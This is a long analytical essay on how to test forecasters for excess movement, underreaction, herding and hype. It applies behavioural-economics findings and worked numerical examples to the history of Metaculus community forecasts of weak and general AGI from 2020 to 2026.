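Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made 593,218 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64% of the forecasters had positive excess movement. Average excess movement was more than four standard errors from zero. Recording errors alone could explain this only if they had a standard deviation of about 13 points when the forecast was 50%, which seems implausible.

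Some forecasters also seemed consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Those with high excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who forecast more often than average. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so some of the movement may have been due to carelessness.

Nordhaus found the opposite in economic forecasts, which were slow to reflect news, so a tester shouldn't assume that AGI forecasters share either fault. The difference may partly be between individuals and groups, since averaging many people's forecasts smooths out their separate swings. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, fit this explanation. Across 286,257 sporting events, they moved only 4.6% too much, and 1.2% too much once Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades.

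They also tested an algorithm that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning during a game from what happened in similar past situations. Across 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little. One possible explanation is that the sport had changed since the earlier games the algorithm used.

The Betfair prices were slightly less rational than their average suggests, because they moved too much early in games and too little near the end. The two errors nearly cancelled, so a tester who reported only the average would have missed both.

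### Weak and strong evidence

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) explains this pattern by how informative the news is. People often know which way a piece of news should change their beliefs without knowing by how much. If they guess a roughly typical amount, they will revise too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

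In the first experiment, 500 people saw descriptions of two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer chose a deck at random and showed them one card from it. They gave the probability that the card had come from each deck, and more accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus. The researchers varied the mix of cards so that the correct probability for the likelier deck ranged from 50.5% to about 95%. Earlier experiments of this kind had rarely looked below 60%, which may be why underreaction had seemed to be the rule.

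People treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction when the correct answer was about 64%. If S is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the change it should cause in the natural log-odds, Augenblick and colleagues found that

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

By this formula, someone who starts at 50% moves to about 56.5% after seeing a card that should move them to 55%, but only to about 83% after seeing one that should move them to 90%. A second experiment, with another 500 people, produced the same pattern when the starting probability was a quarter or a third. The pattern was stronger in people who were less consistent, less practised at the task or less sure of their answers.

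Card decks are an artificial setting, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans how a made or missed shot changed a team's chance of winning, and compared the answers with estimates from past games. The fans overreacted to shots in the first quarter, which reveal little about who will win, and underreacted to shots in the fourth. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, similarly moved too much when the options had months to run, but not in their last two weeks, so the effect evidently persists even when professionals trade with real money.

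### A prediction about AGI forecasters

AGI forecasters see a stream of small benchmark results and an occasional large surprise. If they behave like the people in these experiments, they should overreact to the benchmarks and underreact to the surprises. This is a prediction based on experiments with cards and basketball, and AGI forecasters may behave differently.

The fitted formula gives a rough idea of how large these errors would be. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to AGI by 2035, and a good benchmark result is 1.1 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The forecaster should move to 21.6%, but would move to 22.5%. If good and bad results alternated, the forecast would have about two and a half times as much movement as it should. Suppose instead that a new system does something six times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. The forecaster should go from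 20% to 60%, but would stop at about 50%, and later evidence would on average push the forecast higher.

A forecaster could therefore overreact in quiet months and underreact after a breakthrough. The forecast would show many small reversals in the quiet months, which a tester might take for hype (the next section discusses this sign), and would climb slowly after the breakthrough.

The prediction requires forecasters to notice the small results and know whether each one should move their date earlier or later, and often they don't. Even above-average progress can be a reason to move a date later, as it was for the Redwood researcher in 2025. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure of the direction to underreact. They also found that people respond less to several pieces of evidence together than to one piece as strong as all of them combined. This may affect AGI forecasts,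 because laboratories often publish a dozen benchmark scores on the same day.

In the model in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people who neglect one feature of the evidence overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but this pattern can fail when they neglect several. It may therefore fail for AI results, which have many features to neglect, including the difficulty of the benchmark, the cost of the run and how closely the training resembled the test.

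Testing the prediction requires sorting news into small results and large surprises without looking at how forecasts responded. A tester who knew the responses would tend to label news "large" because forecasters reacted strongly to it, which would hide the underreaction the tester was looking for. One way to avoid this is to ask a separate group, before each release, how likely various scores are, and to count a result as a large surprise only if the group had thought it very unlikely.

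## Telling underreaction, herding and hype apart

Suppose the tests have found drift, meaning that a group's average probability of AGI by 2040 keeps rising and each rise helps to predict the next. The group's members may be reacting too slowly, following each other, or expecting recent progress to continue for longer than it will. They may also be rational. A tester can choose between these explanations by working out how each kind of group would respond to the same event.

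Take a group whose forecasts average 30%. On a known date, a laboratory releases a system that should move the average to 40%, and then nothing relevant happens for several weeks. (The no-news path barely falls in that time, so the calculations ignore it.)

### Underreaction and hype

A forecaster who underreacts closes only part of the gap between their forecast and the one that the evidence supports. If x(t) is the rational forecast and k is the share of the gap that they close each week,

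f(t) = f(t−1) + k[x(t) − f(t−1)]

With k at one half, they move to 35% on the release, then to 37.5%, 38.8% and 39.4% over the next three weeks. They approach 40% but never pass it or turn back. Successive revisions have a correlation of 0.5. An aggregate of old forecasts follows the same equation, but each of its members jumps once, on their next visit to the site, while someone who underreacts keeps revising in small steps.

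Hype, in the sense of extrapolating recent change, makes a forecaster treat one rise as a sign of more to come. A simple version adds a share h of their own last revision to the rational forecast:

f(t) = x(t) + h[f(t−1) − f(t−2)]

With h at one half, they go to 40% in the week of the release, then 45%, 42.5%, 38.8% and 38.1%, before settling at 40% after some smaller swings. Revisions one week apart now have a correlation of +1/3, and revisions two weeks apart have a correlation of −1/3. This forecaster's squared revisions add up to 1.5 times the total for a rational forecaster, while those of the forecaster who underreacts add up to a third of the rational total.

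Share prices may both underreact and overreact to news. *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets* (Hong and Stein, 1999) models a market with two groups of traders. "Newswatchers" each have some private information but don't infer the others' information from prices, so prices absorb news slowly. "Momentum traders" profit from this by following the trend, but because they use only simple rules, they eventually push prices too far.

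If forecasters combined the two equations above, each at a rate of one half, their forecast would rise from 30% to 35%, 40% and 41.3%, then fall to 39.1% two weeks later. A tester who stopped watching at 41.3% would see only underreaction.

### Herding

Economic forecasters often see each other's numbers before they revise their own. In *Copycats and Common Swings*, Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002) studied monthly forecasts of economic growth for 1993 to 1996 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Each forecaster could give up to 24 monthly forecasts of a year's growth, and could see the previous month's average before each revision. They modelled each new forecast as a combination of the forecaster's last forecast, the group's last average and spread, and news. They found that forecasters were drawn toward the group's average, and they warn that a group can converge on the wrong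 value in this way.

A simplified version of their equation, where F is the group's average and c is the strength of its pull, is

f(t) = f(t−1) + c[F(t−1) − f(t−1)] + news

Suppose half the group starts at 20%, half starts at 40%, and c is one half. The release takes them to 35% and 45%, and the following week they move to 37.5% and 42.5%. The gap between the two groups shrinks by half every week, but the average goes straight to 40% and stays there, because the upward and downward pulls cancel. Herding towards the average therefore can't explain drift in the average.

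Following a leader can make a group's average forecast move predictably. Gallo and colleagues mention a strong tendency for British forecasters to cluster around the Treasury's forecast. Suppose that the release moves one prominent AGI forecaster to 40%. Everybody else ignores the release but closes half the gap to the leader's published forecast each week. Members at 20% go to 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and members at 40% stay there. The group's average climbs from 30% to 35%, 37.5% and 38.8%, just as it would under underreaction but a week later. Disagreement falls from 20 points to 2.5, which underreaction alone wouldn't cause.

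Herding can also be rational. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews a model from the early 1990s in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private clue and can see the earlier choices, but not other people's clues. Anyone whose clue exactly cancels what they infer from the earlier choices tosses a coin. If the first two people both adopt, the third should adopt too, even if their own clue is against it, because the first must have had a clue in favour and the second probably did. Nobody can then infer the third person's clue from their choice, so everyone after them is in the same position as the third and adopts too.

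If each clue is right 70% of the time, about a quarter of these cascades settle on the wrong choice, however many people join them. A little new public information can also reverse everyone's choice at once. Full cascades seem less likely among people who publish exact probabilities than among people who only say whether they expect AGI "soon", because a move from 30% to 34% reveals more about someone's evidence than a yes or no.

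### How rational people can have a predictable average

Drift in a group's average forecast doesn't prove that any member is irrational. Suppose everyone in a large group starts at 50% for AGI by 2040, and each member runs their own trial of a new system. A trial succeeds 70% of the time if AGI is coming by 2040 and 30% of the time if it isn't. Members don't see each other's results or forecasts.

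1. By Bayes' theorem, a success takes a member to 70% and a failure takes them to 30%.
2. If AGI is coming, 70% of members have a success. The group's average becomes 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%.
3. Everyone runs a second trial. Two successes lead to 84.5%, one of each to 50%, and two failures to 15.5%. The average becomes 0.49 × 84.5% + 0.42 × 50% + 0.09 × 15.5%, or about 64%.

The average has risen from 50% to 58% and then 64%. If AGI were not coming, it would have fallen to 42% and then 36%. In either case, anyone who saw the first move could predict the direction of the second.

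No member could have used this pattern, because no member saw the average. Someone at 70% after one trial has a 58% chance of rising to 84.5% and a 42% chance of falling to 50%. Their expected next forecast is therefore 70%, which satisfies the martingale rule. Someone with all the group's information would know that 70% of the trials had succeeded and would be almost certain that AGI was coming, so their forecast would differ from the group average.

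*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows that this is a general problem. The law of iterated expectations holds for each person, but it usually fails for the average of people with different information. In the example, after one trial, members asked to guess the group's next average would guess 52% on average, although their average forecast was already 58% and was about to rise to 64%.

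The same problem affects tests that compare forecasts with outcomes. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting theory and practice, a consensus forecast can fail a standard efficiency test even if every forecaster uses partial information efficiently.

This explanation is weaker for a site that displays its community forecast, because rational members would learn from it and much of the drift would disappear.

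### What economists found

Economists can check forecasts against what happened, usually within a year or so. In 2015, Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko used this to test whether forecasters move far enough. They fitted

outcome − forecast = a + β × latest revision + error

If β is positive, the outcome tends to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecast moved too little, while a negative β means it moved too far. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a β of 1.2 for the average forecast of US inflation. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation tended to come in 1.2 points above the new forecast. Across 13 economic variables, their coefficients averaged close to 0.7, and eight of them were positive and statistically significant.

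Coibion and Gorodnichenko explained this with a noisy-information model, in which rational forecasters each see an imperfect signal and therefore give it limited weight. If g is the weight they give to new information,

β = (1 − g) / g

A β of 1.2 implies that g is about 0.45. But if everyone in a group underreacts and closes a share k of the gap each period, the coefficient is (1 − k)/k, which is also 1.2 when k is about 0.45, so a consensus forecast can't distinguish the two explanations. The estimate also depends heavily on the years included. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) found a coefficient of 1.53 for inflation between 1968 and 2017, but only 0.29 from 1984 onwards.

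Individual forecasts provide the missing evidence. If people are rational but have different information, their own revisions shouldn't predict their own errors, so the individual coefficient should be zero. Bordalo and colleagues estimated both coefficients for 22 series of forecasts, taken from two surveys with about 40 forecasters each. These are some of their results:

| Forecast | Consensus coefficient | Individual coefficient |
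|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Real consumption | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

The consensus coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so in nine. The individual coefficient was negative in 14, and significantly so in eight. So individuals tended to overreact while the consensus tended to underreact, but forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates showed underreaction at both levels.

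Individual forecasters can overreact while their average underreacts. Suppose an event warrants a 10-point rise, but each forecaster gets such a noisy view of it that a rational person would move up only 4 points on average. If they all overreact by 50%, which is about what Bordalo and colleagues estimated, they will move up 6 on average. Each has moved too far for what they saw, but the average is still 4 points short and will tend to rise again.

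Recording errors could also make the individual coefficient negative, since a figure recorded too high raises the revision and lowers the error. Bordalo and colleagues therefore used revisions for one date to predict errors for another, and still found overreaction. Herding doesn't explain the result either, because staying close to the consensus should make individuals look as if they underreact. The overreaction also remained after Bordalo and colleagues controlled for each forecaster's earlier distance from the consensus. Some forecasters might exaggerate to stand out, but one of the surveys is anonymous and its results were similar.

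Angeletos and colleagues argue that a single coefficient obscures how errors change over time, because it averages over forecasts made soon after an event and forecasts made much later. They followed the average forecasts of unemployment and inflation for up to five years after large economic shocks. The forecasts at first moved too little and later went too far, with the errors changing sign after about four quarters for unemployment and six for inflation. One alternative method gave only very weak evidence of this for inflation. They attribute the early underreaction to the slow spread of private information. Once that information has spread, they argue, the average forecast goes too far because people tend to expect a shock to last longer than it does.

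### Rational learning that looks like momentum

A forecaster may also be learning about something hidden that affects many results, such as how much further AI can improve through scaling (training larger models with more computing power). Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that scaling can still improve AI a lot. If it can, 80% of quarterly results will be impressive and AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. If it can't, only 40% of results will be impressive and the chance of AGI by 2040 is 20%. Their initial forecast for AGI by 2040 is therefore 32%.

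Four impressive quarters raise the forecaster's estimate to 40%, 50%, 60% and then 68%. Every step follows Bayes' theorem, and before each result the forecaster expected an average revision of zero, even though the chart looks like that of somebody who keeps underestimating progress. The forecaster initially gave this run of results a 10% chance overall, and a 41% chance if scaling does go far.

Averaged over many hypothetical histories, the revisions would show no momentum. But we observe only one history, in which scaling either goes far or doesn't. Adding more forecasters wouldn't help much, because they all see the same results.

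A disappointing result is more revealing than another impressive one. After three good quarters, a bad one would take the rational forecaster from 60% to 44%. A forecaster who closed only half the gap to the rational forecast each quarter would be at 51.5% after the same three good quarters and would fall only to 47.8%. Weeks without news are even more revealing, because the rational forecaster doesn't move until the next result, while the one who underreacts is still adjusting to the last one.

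### The signatures side by side

The table gives the average forecast in the week of the release and in the three weeks after it.

| Explanation | Average forecast | Disagreement after the event | Individual revisions over many events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, same information | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | Unchanged | Unpredictable |
| Rational learning about a hidden quantity | 40% until the next result | Unchanged | Unpredictable, but one history may show a long run |
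| Rational, private information | 35%, 36.7%, 37.5%, 38% | Jumps, then slowly shrinks | Unpredictable |
| Underreaction | 35%, 37.5%, 38.8%, 39.4% | Unchanged | Continue |
| Hype | 40%, 45%, 42.5%, 38.8% | Unchanged | Continue, then reverse |
| Herding towards the average | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | Shrinks quickly | Move towards the earlier average |
| Following a leader | 30%, 35%, 37.5%, 38.8% | Shrinks quickly | Move towards the leader's earlier forecast |

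For private information, the table assumes that everyone gets one independent, imperfect reading of the release's importance each week and gives the four readings weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as they arrive. For underreaction and hype, it assumes that everyone has the fault to the same degree. If some people underreact more than others, disagreement will also change.

It is hard to tell underreaction from private information using the average alone, so the tester needs individual forecasts, especially from people who revised in the week of the release. If those people keep revising in the same direction during quiet weeks, they underreacted. If they don't revise again and the average rises because other members update later, the average was merely stale.

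Individual forecasts from a single event can suggest herding where there is none. In the private-information group, someone whose first reading was unusually impressive will probably get a more ordinary one the next week. On average, each person closes a third of their gap to the group's average that week, even though nobody has seen the average. Correcting a recording error also looks like herding, because a forecast that was wrongly far from the group moves back towards it. Shrinking disagreement is therefore weak evidence of herding. The false pattern from private information disappears only when the tester combines many events, including some that lowered the forecasts.

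A single event is also too noisy. Suppose revisions in quiet weeks are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Chance movements over four weeks would then have a standard deviation of 3 points. A group that underreacts would rise by another 4.7 points in the four weeks after the release, which is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Four independent releases of the same size would raise this to 3.1 standard errors, but few releases should move an AGI forecast by 10 points.

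Finance researchers have far more events to combine. Augenblick and colleagues note robust evidence that a company's share price keeps drifting in the direction of its initial move after an earnings announcement, which suggests investors underreact at first.

Large and small events may need separate tests, because overreaction to one and underreaction to the other could cancel out in a combined average. In card experiments, Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. But *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) reports nearly the opposite for company sales, where forecasters underreacted to moderate news and overreacted to extreme news.

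### What testers can't separate yet

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression requires an outcome, which AGI forecasts don't have. A tester can instead check whether today's revision predicts later ones, as Nordhaus did, but this only detects errors that the forecasters go on to correct. If a group raises its probability from 30% to 35% after a release and stays there, the release may have justified a 5-point rise, or it may have justified 10 points and the group never made the rest of the adjustment. Similarly, the test can't distinguish hype that hasn't reversed from a justified rise.

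Hype and underreaction can also start with the same forecasts. A group that goes from 30% to 40% and then 45% may be extrapolating from news that justified a rise of only 10 points, or it may be responding slowly to news that justified a rise of 20, closing half the remaining gap each week. In this example, the next week's forecast tells the two apart, because it falls to 42.5% if the cause is hype and rises to 47.5% if it is underreaction. Real hype could last for years, though, and when a reversal does come, the tester still has to show that bad news didn't cause it.

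A tester usually cannot establish that forecasters are herding, meaning that they give each other's forecasts too much weight. Other people's forecasts contain information, so a rational person will move towards them. Whether somebody moved too far depends on how accurate those forecasts were, which nobody knows yet. A tester can identify herding when the consensus changes for a reason that carries no information, such as a member deleting their account, and other forecasters follow the change.

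AGI's arrival would help only a little in telling underreaction, herding and hype apart, because there will be only one arrival date, whereas Angeletos and colleagues estimated their consensus coefficients from about 190 quarters of forecasts and outcomes.

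## What the Metaculus AGI forecasts show

Metaculus members have been forecasting AGI since January 2020, so their record is a natural place to try the tests. Most of the shortening in their timelines happened between early 2022 and spring 2023, when the community median for general AI fell from about 2057 to 2031. In 2026 the median was still within about a year of 2031.

### Two questions and a rule for combining answers

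Anthony posted the older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), on 18 January 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a single system must pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the maths section of the SAT, solve a set of language-comprehension problems and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, all without excessive training data. Forecasters call this weak AGI.

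The general-AI question opened on 23 August 2020 and sets a higher bar. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which human judges ask difficult questions to try to unmask it, assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solve interview-level programming problems. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too loose because it doesn't require a system to carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas. The title on the Metaculus page now asks when the system will be "publicly announced", but the page's address still contains the older phrase "publicly known of".

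Metaculus combines the answers by keeping each member's latest forecast, numbering these from oldest (1) to newest (N), and giving forecast n a weight of e^√n. About √N new forecasts can change the result substantially. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 59 forecasts carry half the total weight.

Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. The general-AI question runs until 2199, so a forecast on it lasts about 18 years. Members who still agree with an old forecast can reaffirm it, which makes it count as recent. As Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* points out, this changes the community forecast even though nobody has changed their mind.

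### The record since 2020

Most of the figures from 2025 onwards come from saved copies of the Metaculus pages. Earlier figures come mainly from people who wrote them down at the time, including commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and the New Savanna blogger who wrote *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). Gaensbauer asked for numbers in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) and received quartiles for both questions. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded both medians on 31 October 2022. In spring 2023, soon after GPT-4 was released, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* compared the medians with those of a year earlier. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* includes a reading from February 2026.

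The brackets give the 25th and 75th percentiles where they are available.

| Date of reading | Weak AGI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| 2020 | | about 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| Aug–Nov 2020 | 2032 | | *6 Year Decrease* |
| Feb 2021 | 2036 (2029–2059) | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Oct 2021 | 2047 | | *6 Year Decrease* |
| Early 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
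| 12 Apr 2022 | 2036 | | *6 Year Decrease* |
| 20 Apr 2022 | 2032 (2026–2044) | 2045 (2032–2067) | Gaensbauer |
| 3 Jul 2022 | Mar 2029 | | New Savanna |
| 31 Oct 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 Dec 2022 | Oct 2027 | | New Savanna |
| Spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| Dec 2024 | | 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| 22 Feb 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| 18 Jul 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025–May 2030) | | Metaculus |
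| 9 Aug 2025 | | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027–Dec 2041) | Metaculus |
| 31 Aug 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026–Jun 2030) | | Metaculus |
| Late Oct 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) | Anthony |
| 26 Feb 2026 | | Apr 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 Mar 2026 | | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| May–Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

The 2057 figure is probably right for the first months of 2022, although it looks wrong beside the other readings from that year. A team in a 2022 forecasting tournament, quoted by Hadshar, wrote that the Metaculus date for AGI was 2042 and had "dropped by 15 years in recent months", which also implies an earlier date of 2057. The median was already 2045 by 20 April, so mid-2022 is a few months too late a date for the 2057 figure.

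The figure of about 2070 for 2020 is harder to check. If it is right, the median fell before rising again in 2021. The weak-AGI median showed a similar drop, from 2050 in early 2020, when there were only about 20 forecasters, to 2032 by August.

Between late 2020 and October 2021, the weak-AGI median shifted later by fifteen years, so these forecasts have not moved steadily earlier. Given the February 2021 quartiles, eight months without news would have moved the median by less than a year, so the passage of time explains very little of the shift.

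Since spring 2023, the general-AI median has moved earlier by less than a year overall. But a forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate would have moved their median more than three years later over that time, because AGI didn't arrive. Relative to this no-news path, the community has kept revising towards earlier dates, though much more slowly than in 2022.

### Four years in one week

In early April 2022 the community median fell from 2043 to 2039 within a week. This drop was almost certainly on the weak-AGI question, although people discussed it as a change in "the AGI forecast". The number of forecasters matches the weak-AGI count, and the median kept falling, to 2036 on 12 April and 2032 on 20 April, when the general-AI median was 2045.

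The median's four-year move in one week amounted to roughly 8 percentage points of probability, because each year between 2032 and 2044 had only about 2 points, going by the quartiles of 20 April. A forecaster would go from 42% to 50% for weak AGI by 2039 after seeing evidence 1.4 times as likely if weak AGI was coming by then as if it wasn't. Several impressive AI papers had just appeared, so a rational forecaster could easily have moved that far.

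It is less clear that any forecasters changed their minds. The question had 298 forecasters and received almost 18 forecasts that week. Under Metaculus' formula, the newest 18 would carry about 43% of the weight. On 12 April a commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* noticed that about 60 people had joined within a few days, and suggested that excitement over the papers had drawn them in. If those 60 made the newest forecasts, they carried more than 80% of the weight, and the median could have fallen by many years without any existing member changing their mind.

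The log on the blog New Savanna shows the median moving as visitors arrived. On 19 April the weak-AGI median went from November to June 2032 in under three hours. By the next morning it was at 6 February, and a day later at 30 January. These shrinking steps look like underreaction, but a recency-weighted median also moves this way when many people submit forecasts in a short time. The blogger checked again in December, nine days after the release of ChatGPT, and concluded that the release had not moved the median much. By spring 2023 the median was nearly two years earlier, which could be a slow response to ChatGPT or a prompt one to GPT-4.

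In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked a five-year shortening of the Metaculus timeline in a way that implied more would follow. Within a month the median had moved earlier by about as much again, and he counted this as a successful prediction. A Metaculus forecaster replied that big moves were common in both directions, and gave an 80% chance of a five-year shortening and an 85% chance of a five-year lengthening within three years. Both soon happened. The general-AI median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 some time later. It is easy to predict that a volatile median will eventually move five years earlier, so getting this right is little evidence that the average revision was foreseeable.

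Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked members to predict what date for AGI the site's best forecasters would give two years later. The answer was June 2030. The 81 participants gave a median of May 2035 and put less than a 25% chance on an answer that early, so the result was a moderate surprise. If their forecast dates from the question's close in late April 2022, it was also out of date, because the weak-AGI median had already reached early 2032. Someone who compared the two questions could perhaps have predicted which way this forecast would move.

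### The straight line of 2023

Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported on 24 March 2023 that the general-AI median was only about ten years away. In the discussion that followed, a reader called Gabe M plotted every past median against the date of the forecast and fitted a straight line. The predicted date was falling by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that continued, the predicted date and the actual date would meet on 9 October 2025. (A first version gave 6.5 years per year and a meeting point several months earlier. Downloading the data again was enough to change it.)

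Another reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* objected that the forecast date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped sharply. Gabe M repeated the extrapolation with only the forecasts from 2022 onwards. The median was then falling by 16 years per year, and at that rate it would reach the current date on October 31, 2023. Someone else saw a single steep update in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat and noisy stretch, which would give no reason to expect a further fall.

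The later record allows a comparison of both lines with what happened:

| Date | Line from the whole record | Line from 2022 onwards | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Mar 2023 | 2039 | 2033 | about 2033 |
| Dec 2024 | 2030 | 2005 | 2031 |
| 22 Feb 2025 | 2029 | 2003 | Apr 2030 |
| 9 Oct 2025 | 2025 | 1992 | about 2033 |
| Feb 2026 | 2023 | 1986 | Apr 2033 |

The first line was close to the actual median in December 2024, but only because it was passing the median on its way down. It had started about six years too late, and it implied a fall of more than nine years over the next 21 months, while the median fell by about two. By its own crossing date, the line was off by more than seven years. The second line started in the right place but was badly wrong almost immediately.

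Neither line could have worked for long. A falling line eventually gives dates that have already passed for an event that hasn't happened, so a median can approach the present only if forecasters come to think that AGI is imminent. The failure therefore counts against this particular trend but doesn't rule out smaller or shorter-lived drift.

### Did the median move later in 2025 only because time passed?

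According to 80,000 Hours, the median Metaculus forecast moved from 2031 in December 2024 to 2033 in February 2026. The change is larger in the exact readings, from 4 April 2030 on 22 February 2025 to April 2033 a year later. The median should have moved somewhat later even without any news. How much later depends on the probability the community gave to general AI arriving during that year, which the saved copy doesn't show.

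The forecast gives a 25% chance of arrival by 10 October 2026, nearly 20 months after the forecast date. If forecasters spread that probability evenly over the period, they put about 15.5% in the first twelve months. The no-news median is then the old 58th percentile, which falls between March and October 2032, depending on how the probability is distributed between the published quartiles. On this assumption, the passage of time explains two to two and a half years of the three-year shift.

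That is more than the one year a constant hazard would give. The February quartiles imply a hazard of about 18% a year until October 2026, but only about 9% a year just after the median. The median should slip by the first rate divided by the second, or about two years per year.

But many forecasters may have thought that general AI was much less likely in 2025 than in 2026, especially since it requires a robot that can build a model car. If they put only 5% of their probability on those twelve months, the no-news median is around the end of 2030, and the passage of time explains less than a year of the change. Time alone could explain the smaller, two-year lengthening that 80,000 Hours reports only if the community put about 12% to 16% on those 14 months. The published quartiles allow this, so the two-year lengthening is not clearly more than the passage of time would produce, while the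 three-year one probably is.

Readings from the months in between suggest that forecasts moved later than the passage of time alone required, and then reversed. Even if the 25% was spread evenly, the no-news median for late October 2025 was no later than the end of 2031, but the actual median was June 2033. By mid-March 2026 the actual median had moved back to September 2032, within the no-news range. Later in 2026 it was November 2030, well before that range.

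The aggregate also doesn't follow the no-news path exactly. When a date passes without AGI, members who don't update their forecasts still have probability on it. One member noticed in 2022 or soon after that the community forecast still gave a 4% chance that AGI had already arrived. This leftover probability makes the median move later by less than it should, so the calculation above slightly overstates how much the passage of time can explain.

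### What the revision tests find

Five readings of the general-AI question include quartiles. The end of 2035 falls within the published range in all five, so the probability of arrival by then can be estimated by drawing straight lines between the quartiles. The no-news values are based on the assumption that the 25% chance of arrival before the lower quartile was spread evenly between the date of the reading and that quartile.

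| Reading | General AI by end of 2035 | No-news value | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Apr 2022 | 32% | | |
| 22 Feb 2025 | 68% | 27% | +41 |
| 9 Aug 2025 | 59% | 65% | −6 |
| Late Oct 2025 | 55% | 58% | −3 |
| May–Oct 2026 | 72% | 52% | +20 |

The average revision is 13 points, with a standard error of 11, so t is 1.2. With only four revisions, t would have to exceed about 3.2 to count as unusual. The result is close to worthless anyway, because one revision covers almost three years and another twelve weeks.

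The limit on how far a rational forecast can grow is more useful here, because it doesn't depend on spacing. In 2020 the median was 50 years away, which under a constant hazard means a 19% chance of AGI by the end of 2035. The forecast for that date later rose to 72%, and a rational forecaster who starts at 19% has at most a 27% chance of ever reaching that level. For the end of 2030, the forecast rises from 13% to about 51%, and the limit is almost the same. A rational forecaster could therefore see the median fall from 50 years to a handful about one time in four, so the fall isn't strong evidence of a fault.

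Autocorrelation can't be estimated from four uneven revisions. The weak-AGI medians that the blog New Savanna recorded in 2022 give seven changes, five to earlier dates and two to later ones, in three runs of changes in the same direction. Random order would give 3.9 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the test finds no evidence against random order. It covers only medians, on the dates when the blogger happened to check.

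A tester could do better by downloading the full history, as Gabe M did, but would then have to account for stale forecasts. At least 242 people joined the general-AI question between February and August 2025, or about 1.4 a day. At that rate, new forecasts take up to 39 days to gain half the total weight. Even if every new forecast reflected current opinion and every member was rational, the aggregate's monthly revisions could have a correlation of about 0.6, and its quarterly revisions about 0.2. A monthly correlation of 0.5 would therefore not be evidence of underreaction. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) linked to an analysis of whether Metaculus as a whole is slow to update and gave the answer as "probably no".

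### Do the linked questions contradict each other?

casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2025 the median answer was about 33 months. Yet the medians for weak and general AI were 68 months apart. Added up, the forecasts seem to put superintelligence in mid-2030, three years before general AI. A superintelligent system ought to be able to meet the general-AI criteria, so a commenter in the 2023 discussion had already concluded from similar figures that Metaculus was inconsistent.

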